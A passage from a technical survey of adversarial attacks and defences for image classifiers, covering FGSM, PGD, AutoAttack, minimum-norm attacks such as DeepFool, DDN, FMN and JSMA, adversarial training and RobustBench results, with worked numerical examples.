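2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Add α times the sign of the gradient, where α is the step size.
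4. Move any pixel that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range, back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, T.

For pixels between 0 and 1, the clipping formula that Serban and colleagues give for step 4 becomes min(1, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, x′)), where x′ is the pixel's new value.

Projected gradient descent, in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues made standard in 2017, changes the start and the step size:

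1. Pick a random point in the box of images within ε of the original.
2. Take a step of α along the signs of the gradient at that point.
3. Clip the result to the box and the valid pixel range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. If the attack fails, start again from another random point.

Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, give the iterated method's step size as ε/T, so the steps together can't exceed the budget. PGD has no such limit on its step size and relies on the clipping. This matters when the search first moves a pixel the wrong way. Suppose the gap between the correct logit and the wrong one is

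0.5 − 4δ₁ − δ₂ + 30δ₁δ₂

and the budget is 0.1. At the start, raising either pixel narrows the gap. Once δ₁ is above 0.033, though, raising δ₂ widens it, and the attacker should lower δ₂ instead.

| Attack, starting from the original image | Final perturbation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 |
| Four steps of 0.025 (ε/T) | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 |
| Four steps of 0.05, with clipping | (0.1, −0.1) | −0.1 (the label changes) |

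With steps of ε/T, the second pixel rises by 0.05, and the remaining steps are only enough to bring it back to its original value. It reaches the other side of the box if the steps are twice as long.

Using only the signs helps in practice because every step is the same size even where the gradient is tiny, though an exactly zero gradient still stops the search. In theory, it is less sound. Tao and colleagues show that PGD is ordinary projected gradient ascent with each pixel's step divided by the size of its own gradient entry, and that such steps may fail to converge even on simple convex problems. For example, if the loss for one pixel peaks at δ = 0.03 and the step size is 0.02, a search from zero moves to 0.02 and then alternates between 0.04 and 0.02 without reaching the peak.

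### What each attack costs

The table below compares the attacks on one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The times assume a machine that computes 5,000 gradients per second. The true rate depends on the network and hardware, but the ratios between the attacks' times don't.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Gradients for 50,000 images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 50,000 | 10 seconds |
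| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 500,000 | 100 seconds |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 2 million | 7 minutes |
| Carlini–Wagner, with Chen and colleagues' settings | 9,000 | 450 million | 25 hours |
| Carlini–Wagner, full search | 200,000 | 10 billion | 23 days |

The figures for the Carlini–Wagner attack are upper limits for one target and one starting point.

### An attack inside every weight update

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary training loss with the worst loss within the budget. For a network with weights θ, it tries to solve

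minimise over θ: the average over training images of [ the maximum of J(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum is the fixed-budget problem. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the current network, holds the resulting perturbations fixed, and takes one training step on the altered images. It then has to attack again, because the perturbations were computed for the old weights. With a ten-step attack, each update takes about 11 gradient computations per image instead of one. The attacks for a hundred passes through CIFAR-10 would take under three hours on the machine above, compared with more than six years for the full Carlini–Wagner search.

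A minimum-norm attack also fits this objective poorly because it searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whereas the inner problem is to maximise the loss within a fixed limit on perturbation size.

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that L-BFGS required so much computation that it was hard to experiment with adversarial training. FGSM removed this obstacle. They weighted the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples equally, a first guess that they never tuned. On MNIST, adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, averaged 0.782% error over five runs. Without adversarial training, the larger network had overfitted and its error was 1.14%.

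Adversarial training had a bigger effect on altered digits, reducing the error under FGSM at ε = 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size was much less effective. The error was 86.2% when each pixel was shifted by +ε or −ε at random, and 90.4% when the noise was spread evenly between those limits. Random noise mostly cancels out in the score, so it rarely produces a difficult input.

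Ten-step attacks made training harder to scale. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) explains that the computation grows with the number of attack steps because each step needs a full round of backpropagation. Its PGD training on ImageNet, which it describes as the first at that scale, used 53 machines with one P100 graphics processor each.

Ten steps remain a common choice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses a ten-step attack to train networks with PGD and two later variants, TRADES and MART. It also shows robust overfitting. A ResNet-18 trained this way was most robust on test images just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and became less robust as training continued. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. That error kept changing after the ordinary validation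 error had levelled off.

### One score per model

A fixed budget also makes results easier to compare. The tester sets ε, attacks every test image and reports the share that the network still labels correctly. Each attack either succeeds or fails on an image, so testers can combine several attacks by counting an image as robust only if all of them fail.

A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image. The average of these distances can be misleading because it leaves out any images on which the attack fails, as it does in Carlini and Wagner's test of seven penalties.

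The average can also hide weak images. Suppose one classifier's smallest adversarial perturbations on four images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.2 and 0.3, and another's are all 0.05. The first has the higher average, at 0.13, but keeps only half its labels at ε = 0.03, while the second keeps them all. (A budget of 0.1 would favour the first, so the ranking depends on the ε that the tester chose.)

### What one-step attacks miss

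FGSM usually can't produce a chosen label. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, it reached random targets on only 42% of MNIST digits and 2% of ImageNet photographs, while the iterated version almost always succeeded. A targeted one-step attack moves the image in a straight line set by the signs of a single gradient. If that line never enters the region classified as the target, increasing ε doesn't help.

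The extra steps don't help with every goal. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that multi-step examples transferred somewhat less well than one-step ones, and recommended one-step methods for black-box attacks. Ten years later, Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern on ResNet-50 when they compared one step with ten ordinary steps. But OPS did far better than both, so the recommendation is out of date.

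One-step examples also survived printing better. In the 2016 physical-world experiments, printed adversarial images were photographed with a mobile phone and given to an Inception classifier. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, FGSM examples were the most likely to remain adversarial, while iterated examples aimed at the least likely class were the least likely to do so. Iterated attacks make finer adjustments, which a camera may blur away more easily.

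### Networks that resist only the attack they trained on

One-step attacks cause a more serious problem when they supply the training data. The training loss is then evaluated at only one perturbed point for each image, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ). A network can reduce that loss either by becoming robust throughout the ε-box around x or by distorting its loss surface so that the gradient points towards a harmless perturbation.

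Take an image with one pixel, a budget of 0.1 and the loss

J(δ) = 0.5 + 2δ − 600δ³

With two classes, the predicted label is correct when the loss is below 0.69. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM moves to δ = +0.1, where the loss is 0.1. The network seems to do better on this adversarial image than on the original. But at δ = −0.1 the loss is 0.9, so the predicted label is wrong.

Repeated small steps from the original image don't find this error either, because they stop at the nearest peak, δ = 0.033, where the loss is 0.54. A search from a random point finds the error whenever the starting point is below −0.033, which happens a third of the time. With ten random starts, at least one would find it about 98% of the time.

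*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that one-step adversarial training has a global minimum at which a linear function approximates the network's loss poorly. Networks trained this way remained vulnerable to simple attacks. The paper's remedy was to add adversarial examples made on other, already trained networks, whose gradients the new network can't affect.

Kurakin and colleagues had seen the warning sign when they applied one-step training to ImageNet. Their networks did better on adversarial images than on clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation contains a regular pattern tied to that label, which the network can learn to recognise. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* found the same effect when the attack didn't use the correct labels, so leaked labels can't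 be the whole explanation. The paper argues that the effect can arise in any network trained on one-step examples. For some small perturbations, a step meant to raise the loss lowered it, as in the one-pixel example.

This casts doubt on how much of the fall from 89.4% to 17.9% was real. The 17.9% comes from the same one-step attack used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the trained network on digits altered to fool the original, undefended network, and the error was 19.6%. An attacker without access to the trained network did slightly better than one with full access, a pattern that Gilmer and colleagues later called hardness inversion. The true error at ε = 0.25 is at least 19.6% and could be far higher. Kurakin and colleagues claim only that adversarial training protects against single-step attacks.

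### When one-step training collapses

Later researchers made one-step adversarial training work much better by adding random noise to the image before the gradient step. But it can still fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network keeps resisting the one-step attack while its accuracy under stronger attacks drops to almost zero.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared training methods at four L∞ budgets on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. N-FGSM is one-step training with noise, and N-AAER adds the paper's own penalty to prevent the collapse. The robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack.

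| Training method | Smallest budget | Second | Third | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 22.68% | 14.57% | 10.30% | 0.00% |
| N-AAER | 22.93% | 14.73% | 10.35% | 3.46% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 23.78% | 15.61% | 10.93% | 4.13% |

Training with one step instead of ten lowered the network's robustness by about one percentage point or less at the three smaller budgets. At the largest budget, the network trained with one step had no robustness, though even ten-step training produced very little.

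At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, two networks from 2020 that used fast adversarial training were nearly as robust as the network of Madry and colleagues. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists their robust accuracy as 43.21% and 43.93%, compared with 44.04% for the Madry network. These two networks were much smaller, but they mislabelled more unaltered images.

### Four attacks with nothing to tune

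PGD made testing cheap, but a tester could still choose too few steps, a bad step size or an unsuitable loss, and so report too much robustness. In 2020, Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove these choices. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its parts:

- Auto-PGD (APGD) with cross-entropy, untargeted.
- Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), targeted.
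- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also targeted.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

Auto-PGD sets its own step size according to the number of steps available and how well the search is going. It can shorten the steps when progress stalls, which reduces the overshooting that a fixed step size causes.

DLR addresses the problem that defensive distillation exposed, which is that multiplying all the logits by a large number can make cross-entropy flat. In its untargeted form, DLR divides the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change this ratio, so it can't make the loss flat. For example, if the first class is correct, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give a ratio of 2/4, or 0.5, and logits of 400, 200 and 0 give the same ratio.

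The better search found more errors in a demonstration by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues in *RobustBench*. They attacked 50 CIFAR-10 images, 46 of which an adversarially trained network had labelled correctly. The network still classified 29 correctly after plain PGD, 27 after Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and 26 after an untargeted DLR attack was added. With only 50 images, each one changes accuracy by two percentage points, but plain PGD still missed at least three errors.

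AutoAttack needs up to 9,727 passes per image by Melamed and colleagues' count, about as many as the Carlini–Wagner attack with Chen and colleagues' settings. Speed therefore explains why PGD took over in training better than it explains how researchers test finished networks. Some researchers still have to limit the computation they use for testing. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only three attacks and a quarter of the CIFAR test images, and its scores were about half a point above the official ones.

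Testers often run the older attacks as well. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports accuracy under FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, an L∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack with 30 steps, and AutoAttack. Thirty steps are too few for the original Carlini–Wagner search over constants and thresholds, so an attack reported under that name may not search for the smallest perturbation.

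### RobustBench and its leading scores

RobustBench, by Croce and colleagues, ranks classifiers by robust accuracy, using AutoAttack as its standard test. It accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, make no random choices when classifying an image and don't run an optimisation loop to do so. Defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder, and a fixed set of attacks can't reliably expose them. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

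These are the leading scores, with the CIFAR figures as they stood in April 2026:

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

An ordinary network scores zero on CIFAR-10 at this budget. The best score is 30 points above that of Madry and colleagues' network, but an attacker can still make the leading model mislabel about a fifth of the images it gets right. To reach that score, the model trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the dataset's own 50,000. A single pass through the synthetic images with a ten-step attack would take 3 billion gradient computations.

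Adaptive attacks have changed the order near the top of RobustBench's rankings. MeanSparse is added to an already trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tables give scores for three networks with and without it. The adaptive attack against MeanSparse is Auto-PGD with a smooth substitute for the MeanSparse step on the backward pass.

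| Original network | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the addition raises accuracy under AutoAttack but slightly lowers it under the adaptive attack. It seems to have hindered AutoAttack's search for adversarial examples without making the networks more robust. The accuracy of a 2021 defence that adds a neural differential equation fell further, from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when testers also used adversarial examples made on the network the defence was built from.

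Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, ranks networks by AutoAttack alone, so the MeanSparse network comes out as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% accuracy under attack. His main subject is how much accuracy robust networks lose on unaltered images. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard label 87.49% of these images correctly on average, about 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. He compared more than half of them with a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The gap is nearly the same, 7.9 points, when only exact matches are counted.

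Robustness within the L∞ box doesn't always carry over to other changes to an image. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for an ordinary network and between 22% and 39% for three adversarially trained ones. They note, however, that adversarial training helps on average across the full set of corruptions.

The newest model Bunzel found on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leading scores in 2026 are two years old. There may be stronger networks that nobody has submitted.

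## Faster searches for the smallest perturbation

Fixed-budget attacks are fast, but a tester who wants to know how far an image is from being misclassified must solve the minimum-norm problem. The L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner attacks solve it slowly, mainly because they repeat the search for many values of the penalty constant c. Later attacks need only one run, with some calculating the distance to the boundary directly and others adjusting a radius or a penalty during the search.

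A classifier with two pixels and a curved boundary is enough to compare them. Suppose the correct logit leads the only other logit by

g(δ) = 0.5 − 4δ₁ − 3δ₂ + 15δ₁²

The label changes when g falls below zero. Under L2, the nearest point on the boundary is δ = (0.067, 0.1), at a distance of 0.120.

### Stepping to the nearest boundary

DeepFool (2015) treats every boundary between classes as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats the calculation from there. Each iteration works as follows:

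1. For every wrong class k, compute the logit gap fₖ = Zₖ − Z_y and its gradient wₖ.
2. Estimate the distance to each class as |fₖ| / ‖wₖ‖₂, and pick the class l with the smallest estimate.
3. Add the step (|f_l| / ‖w_l‖₂²) · w_l to the image.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The formula in step 3 sets the length of the step, so no penalty constant is needed. In the curved example, the gap starts at 0.5, and moving along the gradient (4, 3), which has length 5, reduces it. The first step is therefore (0.5/25) × (4, 3) = (0.08, 0.06).

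| | Perturbation δ | Remaining gap g | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one step | (0.080, 0.060) | 0.096 | 0.100 |
| After two steps | (0.093, 0.085) | 0.003 | 0.126 |
| After three steps | (0.094, 0.086) | below 0.00001 | 0.127 |
| Nearest boundary point | (0.067, 0.100) | 0 | 0.120 |

DeepFool lands almost exactly on the boundary, at a point about 6% further from the original image than necessary. Each step is the shortest from the current point, but the steps together may not form the shortest route from the original image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the two-class version is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. That method finds a point on the boundary, but not necessarily the closest one.

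They compared DeepFool with L-BFGS and FGSM on six networks. The sizes below are L2 lengths divided by the length of the image.

| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.20 in 110 ms | 0.25 in over 4 s | 1.0 in 20 ms |
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.11 in 50 ms | 0.12 in over 2 s | 0.39 in 10 ms |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 0.023 in 1,100 ms | 0.024 in over 50 s | 0.12 in 180 ms |
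| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.030 in 220 ms | 0.039 in over 7 s | 0.13 in 50 ms |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 0.0027 in 510 ms | not run | 0.035 in 50 ms |
| ImageNet, GoogLeNet | 0.0019 in 800 ms | not run | 0.047 in 80 ms |

(The ImageNet times come from a graphics processor and the others from a laptop without one.)

DeepFool was at least 30 times as fast as L-BFGS and found slightly smaller perturbations. The comparison with FGSM was less fair, partly because it used L2. The researchers also raised ε until FGSM fooled a network on 90% of images, then used that ε for every image, including those that needed much less. When they measured L∞ instead, using a version of DeepFool designed for that norm, FGSM's perturbations were still two to three times as large as DeepFool's on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

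DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations, but each one requires a gradient for every class, or 1,000 gradients on ImageNet. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool took only ten times as long as FGSM, which computes a single gradient, so the implementation probably considered only a few classes.

This speed also made it practical to train on examples close to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the four smaller networks for five more epochs, using only altered images. DeepFool's examples made the MNIST networks about 50% more robust and Network in Network about 40% more robust. FGSM's examples sometimes made a network less robust. The CIFAR-10 LeNet's test error was 28.6% after training on FGSM's examples, 20.0% after training on DeepFool's, and 22.6% after training on unaltered images.

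The likely reason is that FGSM's perturbations were too large. Doubling or tripling DeepFool's perturbations also reduced the benefit, and some of the enlarged perturbations changed the digit itself from a 1 to a 7. But the robustness figures were measured with DeepFool, so they may overstate how well the retrained networks would resist a different attack.

### Pulling the search back towards the original image

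DeepFool stops at the first adversarial example it finds, and it chooses each step without using the original image. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein introduced in 2019, keeps searching after its first success and does use the original image. Like DeepFool, it treats the decision boundary as flat near the current point. It finds the points on that flat boundary nearest to the current image and nearest to the original, then moves to a weighted average of the two.

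After one step in the curved example, the current perturbation is (0.08, 0.06). DeepFool next moves to (0.093, 0.085), the point on the new flat boundary nearest the current perturbation. The point on the same line nearest the original image is (0.056, 0.105). The true answer, (0.067, 0.1), lies between these two points, so giving even a small weight to the second moves the search in the right direction. The second point stops affecting the search only when the two points coincide on the true boundary. There, the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle, as it must at the nearest point.

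Each time FAB succeeds, it records the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, moves part of the way back towards the original image, and continues. The distance to the flat boundary determines the size of the perturbation, so FAB does not need to search for a constant.

FAB also includes the box constraint in its calculation. In the linear two-pixel example, DeepFool's formula gives an invalid pixel value at the image (1, 1), but FAB's projection would find the valid solution. The untargeted version of FAB still needs a gradient for every class. AutoAttack uses the targeted version, which needs only the gradient of one logit gap at a time.

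### A radius that shrinks after each success

Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN), published in 2018, separates two questions that the penalty constant mixes together: which way to go and how far. The gradient determines the direction, and a simple rule determines the distance:

- Direction: d = δ + α · (gradient of the loss) / ‖gradient‖₂, where α is the step size.
- Radius: multiply ε by 0.95 if the current image fools the network, and by 1.05 if it doesn't.
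- New perturbation: δ = ε · d / ‖d‖₂, with any invalid pixel values clipped.

Suppose DDN has already found the best direction in the curved example and starts with a radius of 0.1. The first four radii fail, and the fifth, 0.1216, succeeds. DDN then shrinks the radius to 0.1155, which fails, and grows it to 0.1212, which succeeds. Each pair of changes multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful radius slowly falls. After 13 gradient computations it reaches 0.1203, within about 0.1% of the true minimum. In a real attack, the direction improves at the same time as the radius.

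Rony reports that DDN achieved L2 results comparable to those of the best attacks of the time in far fewer iterations. It placed first in untargeted attacks and third in targeted attacks in the NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where attackers had only black-box access. Like DeepFool, it was fast enough to generate training examples near the decision boundary, and networks trained on them had the best L2 robustness achieved until then on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

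The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which Maura Pintor and colleagues published in 2021, extends the adjustable radius to all four common norms. It takes a gradient step and then projects the result onto the set of perturbations no larger than the current radius. Only this projection depends on the norm. For the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0), it works like this:

| Norm | Radius | Projected perturbation | What the projection does |
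|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | (0, −0.4, 0) | Keeps the largest change |
| L1 | 0.5 | (0.2, −0.3, 0) | Moves each change towards zero by the same amount |
| L2 | 0.25 | (0.15, −0.2, 0) | Scales everything down |
| L∞ | 0.35 | (0.3, −0.35, 0) | Cuts off changes above the limit |

Until it first fools the network, FMN estimates the radius from the logit gap and the gradient, much as DeepFool does. After that, it shrinks the radius when the current image fools the network and expands it otherwise. These changes get smaller over the run, so the radius settles instead of continuing to swing by 5%.

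### Turning a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one

A tester could also find the smallest perturbation by running a fixed-budget attack at many budgets, but each budget needs its own complete run. Scionis and colleagues avoid the repeated runs with APGD_min, a version of Auto-PGD that changes its budget during a single run. They chose Auto-PGD because it is among the best attacks for L1 and L∞.

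APGD_min starts from the linear estimate of the distance, the logit gap divided by the dual norm of the gap's gradient. In the curved example, this gives 0.5/5 = 0.1 for L2 and 0.5/7 ≈ 0.071 for L∞. The attack then adjusts the budget by FMN's rule, shrinking it towards the size of the best perturbation after a success and expanding it after a failure.

Auto-PGD's step size has to change too, since a step that suits a large budget would overshoot a small one. APGD_min scales the step in proportion to the budget. At set checkpoints it can also halve the step and restart from the best adversarial example found so far. These are the only changes for L2 and L∞. The L1 version also keeps Auto-PGD's features for that norm, including steps that change only some of the pixels and a projection that satisfies the L1 limit and the box constraint together.

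### Letting the optimiser choose the penalty

Other attacks keep a penalty but adjust its weight during the search. They look for a balance between two terms:

‖δ‖₂² + λ · g(δ)

Here λ multiplies the misclassification term, as c does in the Carlini–Wagner attack. The attack lowers this total by changing δ, and after each step it updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + s · g(δ))

The constant s controls how fast λ changes. While the label is still correct, g is positive and λ rises, which puts more weight on changing the label. Once the label changes, g is negative and λ falls, which lets the perturbation shrink.

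In the curved example, the right value of λ is 1/15, or 0.067. The table starts from 0.03 with s = 0.1 and assumes that the attack finds the best δ for each value of λ:

| λ (multiplies the misclassification term) | Best perturbation | Remaining gap g | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | (0.041, 0.045) | 0.225 | 0.061 |
| 0.053 | (0.059, 0.079) | 0.080 | 0.098 |
| 0.061 | (0.063, 0.091) | 0.034 | 0.111 |
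| 0.064 | (0.065, 0.096) | 0.015 | 0.116 |
| 0.067 (the limit) | (0.067, 0.100) | 0 | 0.120 |

The remaining gap shows how much λ still has to change. The Carlini–Wagner search over c uses only the success or failure of each complete trial, so each trial provides much less information. In practice, attacks that update λ take one gradient step on δ between updates instead of solving for the best δ each time. They keep the smallest successful perturbation they find.

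Primal-Dual Gradient Descent (PDGD), from 2021, applies this idea to L2, with gradient steps on both the perturbation and the weight. Its companion, Primal-Dual Proximal Gradient Descent (PDPGD), also covers L0, L1 and L∞, whose size terms have corners or jumps that ordinary gradient steps handle badly. PDPGD takes a gradient step on the misclassification term alone, then reduces the perturbation's size in a separate operation. For L1, this is the shrinking operation from Chen and colleagues' elastic-net attack. For L0, it sets every change below a threshold to zero and keeps the rest unchanged. Scionis and colleagues replaced the L0 operation with one based on a smoother measure of size, to change fewer pixels.

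The Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks (ALMA), also from 2021, adds a further penalty on any remaining gap and makes the penalty steeper if the gap isn't closing. It also averages successive values of λ, so a single unusual step has less effect on the search. Scionis and colleagues tested ALMA for L1 and L2.

### Counting changed pixels

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). Since the number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, JSMA adds pixels to the perturbation until the label changes.

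JSMA is targeted. For each pair of pixels, it adds up two sets of derivatives:

- A is the rate at which the target's logit rises when both pixels get brighter.
- B is the rate at which the sum of all the other logits rises.

The attack picks the pixel pair with the largest −A × B among pairs for which A is positive and B is negative. It sets both pixels to full brightness, removes them from the candidates, and recomputes the derivatives. It repeats this until the network outputs the target label or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

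The attack uses pairs because few single pixels meet both conditions. Suppose one pixel has A = 5 and B = 0.1, and another has A = −0.5 and B = −6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they have A = 4.5 and B = −5.9, which gives a score of 26.55.

The researchers tried to turn each of 30,000 MNIST digits into each of the other nine digits, changing at most 14.5% of the pixels. The attack succeeded 97.1% of the time, and successful attacks changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. At two pixels per round, that takes 16 rounds. With backpropagation, each round needs only two gradients, one for the target's logit and one for the sum of the other logits, so a typical success would take about 32 gradients. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7% of the time.

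The changes can be visible even when the attack alters few pixels, because each altered pixel turns fully white. People recruited online correctly read 95.3% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more changed.

JSMA is practical on small images because an MNIST digit has only 306,936 pairs of pixels. Inception v3 takes 268,203 input values, which form about 36 billion pairs. Storing a 32-bit score for each pair would take 144 gigabytes, and the attack must recompute the scores every round. If a round took a twentieth of a second on a digit, one on an ImageNet photograph would take more than an hour and a half at the same speed per pair. Carlini and Wagner describe their L0 attack, which shrinks the set of pixels it may change instead of growing it, as the first published L0 attack to produce chosen labels on ImageNet.

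JSMA also never takes back a choice, so an early pair stays in the perturbation even if later pairs make it unnecessary. σ-zero, which Antonio Emanuele Cinà and colleagues presented in 2025, can revise every pixel at every step. It replaces the count with a smooth approximation:

‖δ‖₀ ≈ Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 of a pixel and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The slope is about 16.5 at the smaller change and 0.07 at the larger one, so gradient descent pushes the small change towards zero and has little effect on the large one. With the squared L2 size, gradient descent instead pushes hardest on the largest changes.

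Gradient steps rarely bring a pixel's change to exactly zero, so σ-zero also resets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold after a success, which resets more pixels, and lowers it after a failure. The threshold works much like the radius in DDN. In Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating the Evaluators*, the four strongest of 102 attacks are σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD, though some of the same researchers developed σ-zero.

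### Does an L1 attack need large changes?

In the linear two-pixel classifier, the smallest L1 perturbation puts the whole change into one pixel and has a size of 0.125. Spreading the change over both pixels increases the L1 size only slightly. If no pixel may change by more than 0.1, the best perturbation is (−0.1, +0.033), with an L1 size of 0.133. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested whether spreading the change also adds little to the L1 size in real networks.

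They limited both the total change and the largest single change:

‖δ‖₁ ≤ B and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ cap, with x + δ in [0,1]ⁿ

The budget B was 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet. They ran FMN and two fixed-budget attacks, SLIDE and the L1 version of Auto-PGD, against six ordinary networks. For each of the 18 combinations, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success rate.

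A cap of 32/255 or lower was enough every time. At the chosen caps, the largest change fell by a median of 80%, and the effective number of changed values, ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂², nearly tripled in the median case. The median attack kept 97% of its success, but this figure is not very informative by itself because the selection rule excluded anything below 95%. How low the caps could go is more informative. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 reduced Auto-PGD's success rate only from 89.0% to 85.0%. Using the full budget at that cap means changing at least 1,275 values.

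The attacks have to enforce the cap on each pixel's change during the search. Suppose a step proposes (0.30, −0.10, 0.05) and the L1 budget is 0.3. The ordinary projection gives (0.25, −0.05, 0). With a cap of 0.2, the combined projection gives (0.2, −0.075, 0.025), which moves the first pixel's excess to the other two. Clipping the finished perturbation to the cap would give (0.2, −0.05, 0) and leave 0.05 of the budget unused.

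Shirian and colleagues measured the difference on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a cap of 16/255:

| Attack | Cap applied afterwards | Cap applied during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 46.7% success | 92.2% success |
| FMN | 3.8% success | 91.9% success |

One would expect FMN to suffer more from late clipping, because its search stops just past the boundary.

Some attacks succeeded more often with a cap than without one. On an ImageNet vision transformer, Auto-PGD's success rate was 63.5% without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many perturbations that would have succeeded. Some retention figures are therefore too high, because they compare the capped attack with a weak baseline. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, retention changed little with stronger searches. With the cap, Auto-PGD with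 five restarts kept 95.8% of its success, and FMN with 500 steps instead of 100 kept 96.3%.

The result doesn't carry over reliably to adversarially trained networks. Auto-PGD could use a cap of 32/255 against a network trained to resist L1 attacks, but against two networks trained for L∞, it met the 95% rule only without a cap. This makes sense, since L∞ training teaches a network to resist small changes spread over many pixels. SLIDE seemed to tolerate a cap of 4/255 on the ImageNet version. However, without a cap it had succeeded on only 6.0% of images, compared with 20.8% for Auto-PGD, so its result is weak evidence about what the network can resist.

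Spreading the change also reduced the difference between the altered ImageNet photographs and the originals, as measured with two learned similarity metrics rather than human ratings. For Auto-PGD on ResNet-50, the difference fell by 68% on one metric and 62% on the other.

### What each method adjusts

Scionis and colleagues ran DDN, FMN, ALMA, PDGD, PDPGD, σ-zero and APGD_min for 500 steps each, with one forward and one backward pass per step. Each attack therefore used 500 gradient computations, one-eighteenth of the 9,000 that the Carlini–Wagner attack can use with Chen and colleagues' settings. All seven attacks can target a chosen class.

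| Method | Norms | Goal | What sets the perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner (2016) | L0, L2, L∞ | Targeted | Repeated searches over c, plus frozen pixels for L0 or a threshold for L∞ |
| DeepFool (2015) | L2, with versions for other norms | Untargeted | Distance to the nearest linearised boundary |
| JSMA (2015) | L0 | Targeted | Number of pixels changed before the target label appears |
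| DDN (2018) | L2 | Either | Radius that shrinks after success and grows after failure |
| FAB (2019) | L1, L2, L∞ | Either | Projection onto the linearised boundary, with a pull towards the original |
| FMN (2021) | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | Either | Adjustable radius with smaller changes over time |
| ALMA (2021) | L1, L2 | Either | Penalty weight updated during the run |
| PDGD (2021) | L2 | Either | Penalty weight updated during the run |
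| PDPGD (2021) | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | Either | Updated penalty weight and a separate shrinking operation |
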